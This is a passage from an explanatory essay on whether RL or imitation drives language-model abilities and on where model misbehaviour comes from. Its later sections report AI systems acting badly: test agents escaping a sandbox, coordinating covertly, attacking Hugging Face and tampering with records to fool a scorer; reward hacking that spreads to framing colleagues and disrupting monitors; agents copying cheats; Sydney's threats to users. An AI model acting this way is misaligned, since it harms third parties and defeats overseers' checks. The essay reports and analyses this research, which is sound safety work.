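Lucky guesses could also produce this pattern. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it rarely got right. On AIME 2024, it did so for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a guess would have to pass every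 test.

By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given, so imitation had added solutions that the base model couldn't readily find. This supports Byrnes's view of what imitation can do, though by his own rule the gain should be credited to RL, because the model it imitated, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with RL.

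### Tasks the base model never solves

ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, seemed to show the opposite. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, and reported that it could solve some tasks that its base model could not, however many attempts the base model had. Byrnes notes that their graphs stop at 256 attempts.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave the ProRL models and their base model far more attempts, up to 16,384 on some tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions at the first attempt and the base model only 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a task about counting legs, ProRL led at first by 28% to 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model led by 40% to 30%. Across all the benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions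 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Only 9 of the 48 were in mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, however, the first version of ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested.

ProRL is an imperfect test of how far RL can go beyond human imitation. Its "base model" had already learned to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may have started with much of what RL can teach. The AIME 2024 results are also hard to interpret, because random guessing would solve nearly all the problems within the 8,192 attempts allowed. The base model solved 93.3% of them, compared with 83.3% for ProRL.

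The number of attempts also misleads in the other direction when a solution takes many steps. Suppose it takes twenty, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting all twenty right is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so a million attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises each step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95²⁰, or 36%. On a graph, only the RL-trained model would appear able to solve the problem, even though the base model often gets each individual step right. Byrnes wouldn't call this a new way of solving problems, and he suspects that ProRL's successes are of this kind.

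But by his own measure, the example makes RL look more important. Raising the success rate on each of twenty steps from 10% to 95% takes a total of 65 bits of selection, not 10. He answers that a random network would also be much further from solving a long problem. If each step requires ten particular tokens out of 100,000, a random network has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of solving the whole problem, and imitation supplies about 3,260 bits before RL adds 65.

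A model that never completes a problem gets no reward for it, which raises the question of how RL could get from 10% to 95%. Qu (2026) studied this in *Primitives and Paths*, using artificial tasks and three small language models. Some of the models could carry out every individual step reliably but still learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of training on demonstrations of combined steps, the models occasionally produced complete solutions, and RL then improved the models substantially. Qu argues that there is no general answer to whether RL adds abilities or only amplifies them, because it depends on which steps the model can carry out and how often it already combines them.

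Other results fit this view. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, applying RL directly to a partly trained base model raised its success rate on grade-school problems at both 1 and 32 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning, RL mainly made existing solutions more likely. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools over several turns. On one class of tasks, the RL-trained model did worse on a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, but was even at about 4 attempts and 4 percentage points ahead at 64. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that interaction over several turns might let RL find something new.

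### A few tokens in every hundred

Researchers can also compare a base model with its rewarded version one token at a time. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for SimpleRL and DAPO, two models that other researchers had trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. SimpleRL's training kept it close to the base model, while DAPO's let it move further away. The base model's probabilities for the next token were almost the same as the rewarded model's at more than 98% of the positions in SimpleRL's answers and more than 83% in DAPO's.

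Meng and colleagues then let one model write an answer and had the other choose the token wherever the two differed enough. Here is what happened on AIME 2024:

| Who writes, and who steps in | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with SimpleRL's choices | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, with the base model's choices | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
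| Base model, with DAPO's choices | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, with the base model's choices | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing a few dozen tokens was enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's performance, or to lower SimpleRL to the base model's. Where the base and rewarded models differed substantially, the rewarded model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

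*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a smaller model on 120 AIME problems. RL had raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model reached 18.4% when about 4% of the tokens came from the rewarded model, and 13.2% when it was only made to begin with "Alright", as the rewarded model does. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later borrowed tokens, so the base model apparently needs guidance on when to reconsider, not just a prompt to do so. An interpretability study that Byrnes cites similarly found that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has.

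Zhang and colleagues' results give less support to another of his sources, which reported that a better way of sampling from a base model can nearly match RL. The method favours whole answers to which the model already assigns a high probability, for example by raising their probabilities to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy a little on an easier test, from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for RL, and gave no consistent gain on AIME.

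RL can have a large effect even when it changes few tokens. In these experiments, the rewarded model was needed to identify which tokens to change. Small changes in probability also multiply. If DAPO makes each of 280 choices three times as likely, an answer that contains them all becomes 3²⁸⁰, or about 10¹³³, times as likely. This doesn't measure the gain in ability, since there may be many other routes to the right result, but it shows how a model could produce an answer its base model never would while nearly always choosing words that are plausible under the base model.

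### Which bits matter

The most serious objection to the argument from information is that some bits matter more than others. Pretraining stores an enormous number of facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that a working RL algorithm fits in about 500 lines of code, and that changing a model's goals and habits of reasoning might take similarly little information but matter far more than facts like these. Byrnes agreed that such facts matter less, but maintained that pretraining is relevant to goals. A base model continues "I'm cold" with something about putting on a coat, and once the model can use tools, expectations like this can turn into actions.

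Beren Millidge makes the related point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that most of pretraining's bits concern predicting the next token, which few people care about in itself, while RL's few bits all concern success at the task. This would explain why RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and why training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. As a rough illustration, suppose only one in a thousand of pretraining's bits is useful for the tasks developers want done. If pretraining and RL use equal compute, RL's share of the useful information rises from Byrnes's 0.01% to about 9%, or from Ord's ratio of a millionth to 0.1%. Nobody knows the right correction, so counting bits can't settle the dispute alone.

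Millidge still thinks RL provides too few bits of information to teach something like language from scratch, and works only when pretraining has already brought the model close to success. Byrnes considers the two essays complementary.

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and training methods from 2025 or earlier, and Byrnes warns against relying on them too much. Their results may also depend on what the base model already knows. Wu, Wang and colleagues found in *Mirage or Method?* (2026) that several surprising claims about RL, such as that one training example can be enough or that rewards needn't be very accurate, held mainly when the base model was already good at the task. Ordinary RL kept working on harder tasks where those shortcuts failed. Giving a 2026 frontier base model a thousand attempts at current programming or mathematics problems would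 be a better test than any of these, and a reader asked Byrnes whether anyone had done so.

### How much computing goes to rewards

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their training compute, so the figures for 2026 are mostly guesses. Byrnes vaguely recalled hearing that more than half went to RLVR. He switched to 20% after a reader passed on an AI model's guess, which was based on public models and hints about private ones. He still said the true share could be over half.

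At least one company seems to have used more compute for RL than for pretraining the base model. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor disclosed this about its coding model Composer 1.5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That limits the total but doesn't show how Anthropic divided it between pretraining and RL.

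RL's share of training also depends on whether one counts arithmetic operations or chip time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL runs chips at 5% to 20% of their maximum speed, and pretraining at 15% to 35%. At the middle of each range, if 20% of a developer's operations go to RL, RL takes up about a third of its chip time. If half of them do, RL takes up two-thirds.

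Byrnes argues that RL gets little information out of each unit of compute, so a large share of compute going to RL wouldn't refute him. To explain why companies would spend so much on such an inefficient method, readers of his essay suggested that pretraining is now so large that further increases bring little improvement, so the next unit of compute may help more in RL. OpenAI's recent models fit that explanation. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of improvement came from RL and other later training alone. RL can thus account for most of the recent progress even if imitation produced most of the models' abilities.

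### Open problems and a human ceiling

In 2026, AI models solved open problems in mathematics, including some of the most famous. A model that could only repeat what people had already worked out would have failed. It is harder to tell whether these models are limited to ideas close to those that people already have.

Byrnes thinks the results available by July were consistent with such a limit. His main example was a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians with the right background could understand the solution quickly, using concepts they already had. He compared this to learning a stranger's name rather than studying textbooks for years. If most of the models' ability came from RL, he would expect something more like AlphaGo Zero, which built up its own knowledge of Go. Language models instead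 absorb what mathematicians have built and then, in his view, adjust it slightly. He was less sure about a result on the Jacobian conjecture because, as far as he knew, the model's reasoning had not been released.

A commenter objected that this argument holds AI to a higher standard than mathematicians, whose discoveries also tend to consist of a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. In the commenter's view, a readable AI proof that does the same is no evidence of a ceiling on AI's ability, and a model that repeatedly finds ideas experts missed has already surpassed them in the respect that matters. Byrnes replied that this holds only for small advances. Over 200 years, he argued, such advances added up to entire subjects that earlier mathematicians couldn't have followed, and he has seen no language model build anything comparable.

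Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, gives another reason to doubt a fixed ceiling. Some models keep improving when they get far more computing power for a task than they had for any task in training. Tillman expects teams of models and better management of long contexts to extend this improvement. If they do, a model could make many small advances, each building on the last, as people did to get from elementary number theory to the modern subject. That would answer Byrnes's objection without requiring RL to supply a body of knowledge from scratch.

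The later, more famous results weaken any claim that imitation keeps AI below the best human mathematicians, but they don't show how much of the success came from RL. Mathematics has both a vast human literature to imitate and answers that a program can check, and Byrnes expects language models to do best when they have both. A clearer test would be a subject with reliable checks and almost no human ideas to copy, and he knew of no language model that had mastered one.

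## Misbehaviour learned from people and misbehaviour learned from reward

A model that learns from both human text and rewards could get its faults from either. Byrnes thinks a system built by imitation goes wrong in the ways people do, while one built by reinforcement learning ruthlessly pursues a high score by any means it can find. His example of humanlike misbehaviour is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023.

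### The Sydney chatbot

Sydney was supposed to help people search the web. It usually answered ordinary questions politely, but it could become hostile in arguments. After one user published its confidential rules, it told him "My rules are more important than not harming you", an exchange reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1*. Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* collects more examples, including one in which Sydney wrote that it didn't care whether the user was dead or alive. When a New York Times reporter asked about its darkest hypothetical fantasies, Sydney listed making a deadly virus and getting people to argue until they killed each other.

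Many of these users were provoking Bing's chatbot. But people who commented on Hubinger's post said that similar provocation didn't make ChatGPT hostile, and one got a suspicious reply from Bing to a harmless question about pictures made from keyboard characters. Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes answered in the tone of the questions. A model that predicts human dialogue should match the user's tone, because people often answer an insult with an insult.

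Byrnes says Sydney had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with no RL. He relies on Branwen, who suggested soon after the launch that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 on sample dialogues. In a presentation about the training, Microsoft described supervised learning and didn't seem to mention anything like ChatGPT's RLHF. Microsoft also had less than two and a half months between ChatGPT's release and Sydney's, which Branwen thought was far too little time to recreate the whole RLHF process. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

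Microsoft might instead have used RLHF to give the chatbot a different personality, or the chatbot's hidden instructions to resist manipulation might have made it defensive. Branwen later wrote that the original guess had been confirmed, but most of the evidence in the discussion is circumstantial. It also doesn't separate the effect of skipping RLHF from the effect of poor fine-tuning data. For example, Sydney repeated itself a lot, but a commenter pointed out that some earlier models without RLHF did not.

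Sydney supports the worry that a model trained to copy a huge number of strangers may end up copying an unpleasant one. The case is weaker evidence of danger, because Sydney made threats but had little power to act on them. One commenter argued that a model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without actually thinking of any. Another replied that if the model could also send commands to other computers, it might matter little whether it wanted to kill someone or was only playing a character who did.

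### Attacking another company to learn about a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

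OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that this was the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning.

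OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that many continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. The agents were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, and the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI illustrated its account with the CoastRunners boat, but the boat could only hit targets in a video game, while the agents could reach another company's servers. This kind of danger made imitation attractive in 2016.

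How much of this came from reward training is less certain. METR's investigation didn't cover training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced it. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the misbehaviour. It also found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software, so the same model could behave very differently in different settings.

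Some of what the agents did doesn't look like score-seeking. Several risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and METR found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorized, then continued after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". People under group pressure behave in similar ways, although OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer.

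### Learning to cheat, then behaving badly elsewhere

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can affect a model's behaviour beyond the tasks on which the model learned it, which makes it more worrying. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

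Outside researchers couldn't check this directly because they had neither Claude's parameters nor Anthropic's training tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, repeats the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The researchers used programming-contest problems that are hard to solve honestly, and left three ways to cheat, such as ending the program with a success signal before the tests ran. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 artificial articles, blog posts and papers about such cheats, and its instructions didn't mention the cheats.

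All four models learned to cheat in the first version, under most settings, even though their instructions forbade it. In the second, only the two Olmo models did. Here is how often those two then misbehaved in tests that had nothing to do with programming contests, with two training runs for each:

| Model | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
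| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misbehaviour came from the test of whether the model would frame a colleague, and the models did much better on several other tests. The effect is real in some models but uneven. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models might show it more strongly, but they tested none with more than 120 billion parameters.

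They also found that a stronger KL penalty, which keeps a model closer to its starting point, did not stop the larger Olmo model from learning to cheat. However, the model's written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. With no penalty, it more often wrote openly about cheating, and it misbehaved more in the other tests. The penalty may have done more to keep the model's reasoning looking ordinary than to keep it honest.

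### Which character the model plays

Imitation alone can have the same broad effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

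The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned from the reason given for the request. One explanation is that further training changes which of the base model's many characters it plays. Anthropic calls its version of this idea the "persona selection model". Someone who secretly puts security flaws in other people's programs is probably malicious in other ways too, and a model trained on human text has learned this association. The association doesn't apply to someone who supplies flawed code for a class, because they needn't be malicious.

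This would also explain why reward hacking leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. The reward trains the model to cheat, and the model then draws on what it learned from human text about what else a cheat would do. It therefore makes little sense to attribute the misbehaviour to only one source.

One remedy that follows from this idea is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may use the cheat. Cheating with permission is weak evidence of bad character in a person, so the model should have less reason to behave badly elsewhere. Byrnes accepts that this seems to reduce the damage. The method leaves the cheating in place and tries only to change what the model learns from it.

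If models learn characters from text, text about AI could affect how they behave. Branwen warned in 2023 that the articles and posts about Sydney would become training data, and that any later model could learn the character from them. About a year and a half later, Branwen pointed to reports of Sydney-like personalities in Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot. These reports are anecdotal, and the models could have become hostile for other reasons.

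Golechha and colleagues have better evidence. In two of their four models, training on the artificial documents about cheating made misbehaviour more common before any RL, even though the documents weren't written to stress a link between cheating and other bad behaviour. The other two models showed no significant change, and neither did Anthropic's, so the effect isn't reliable. That stage of training also didn't mix the documents with ordinary text, whereas the articles about Sydney are a tiny part of a new model's training data.

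### Agents that copy each other's cheating

A model can also pick up cheating without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

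Vaid compares this to research finding that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval, and suggests that models learned the same tendency from human text. Some of the results fit this explanation. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated but not whether the system had accepted the cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. A warning from an honest teammate reduced this number to 18.

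Other results look more like score-seeking. In one condition, agents worked alone and saw no teammates' work, only a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group of agents who worked in teams and had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents working alone had nobody to conform to, but they had learned what would count as success. A teammate's cheat can also simply show an agent how to cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

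The habit of cheating didn't last well. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Cheating spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, but when those networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The agents seem to have been responding to what they could currently see rather than changing in a lasting way.

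Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but a case at DeepMind suggests that nobody has to. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked its mathematical proofs. The system automatically saved accepted proofs to a shared library, and other agents found the fraudulent ones when they searched it for good techniques.

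It is harder to tell how much copying contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. The misbehaviour seems to have spread from agent to agent, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent probably wouldn't have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that were already inclined to misbehave, as well as leading others to misbehave.

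### Does reward training dilute decency?

Byrnes thinks language models have some decency because they imitate people, and that reward training gradually dilutes it, though he doesn't claim to know how quickly. He argues that more reward training is a bad sign if imitation still accounts for most of what models can do and a comparatively small contribution from rewards already causes obvious trouble.

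One reader of Byrnes's essay doubted that starting from human text is so reassuring. The reader argued that human text includes the private notes of cruel people and stories about aliens written to be as strange as possible, and that reward training might combine and exaggerate any of it. Byrnes called this a reasonable position. He thinks human text, though not especially virtuous, is much better than what he expects from a system that gets its abilities purely from rewards.

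Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report results that seem to contradict him. They compared models before and after training on mathematics or code, using 1,418 prompts that invite harmful answers. Harmful answers were 3 percentage points less common on average after RLVR, but 25 points more common after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

Individual models differed from the average. On the largest set of prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 63% to 38% for one mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, but rose from 10% to 16% for a model with 32 billion. The comparison with fine-tuning also gives little evidence about imitating people, because the two fine-tuned models had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which Byrnes would count as a product of RL. Ren and colleagues had likewise found that copying another model's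 long mathematical reasoning made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Cho and colleagues also have a theoretical explanation, which helps show where their result should hold. As in RLHF, training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each approach to a problem by exp(reward/β), and here the reward is that approach's chance of success. If safe and unsafe approaches succeed equally often, training makes successful approaches more common but leaves the proportion of safe ones unchanged. Equal success rates are plausible for school mathematics, where willingness to write hate speech doesn't help anyone get the right answer.

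But cheating does help when a task allows it. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, cheating always passes the tests, and honest attempts pass 10% of the time. By the same formula, the best policy cheats 27% of the time for β = 0.25 and 99% of the time for β = 0.1. The theorem is therefore consistent with all the failures in the programming experiments. Cho and colleagues measured how models respond to harmful requests and didn't test whether they cheat.

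Evidence from newer models also counts against a simple version of dilution, in which decency falls steadily as reward training increases. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models found that what the company calls biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. Anthropic suspects that better RL and alignment training tasks were responsible. OpenAI now also rewards models for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely. Rewards can teach restraint if developers can tell it from ruthlessness. That condition is significant because Anthropic also says its checks before release had failed to reveal misalignment this severe.

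The most direct test of dilution so far is a control run by Golechha and colleagues, who gave the models the same RL on the same kind of programming problems but disabled the cheats. If reward training by itself makes models less decent, these models should have become worse too. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved significantly more when cheats had worked during training than when they had been disabled, which suggests that what the reward encouraged mattered more than the amount of training. However, the smaller Olmo model became slightly more prone to misbehaviour even with the cheats disabled.
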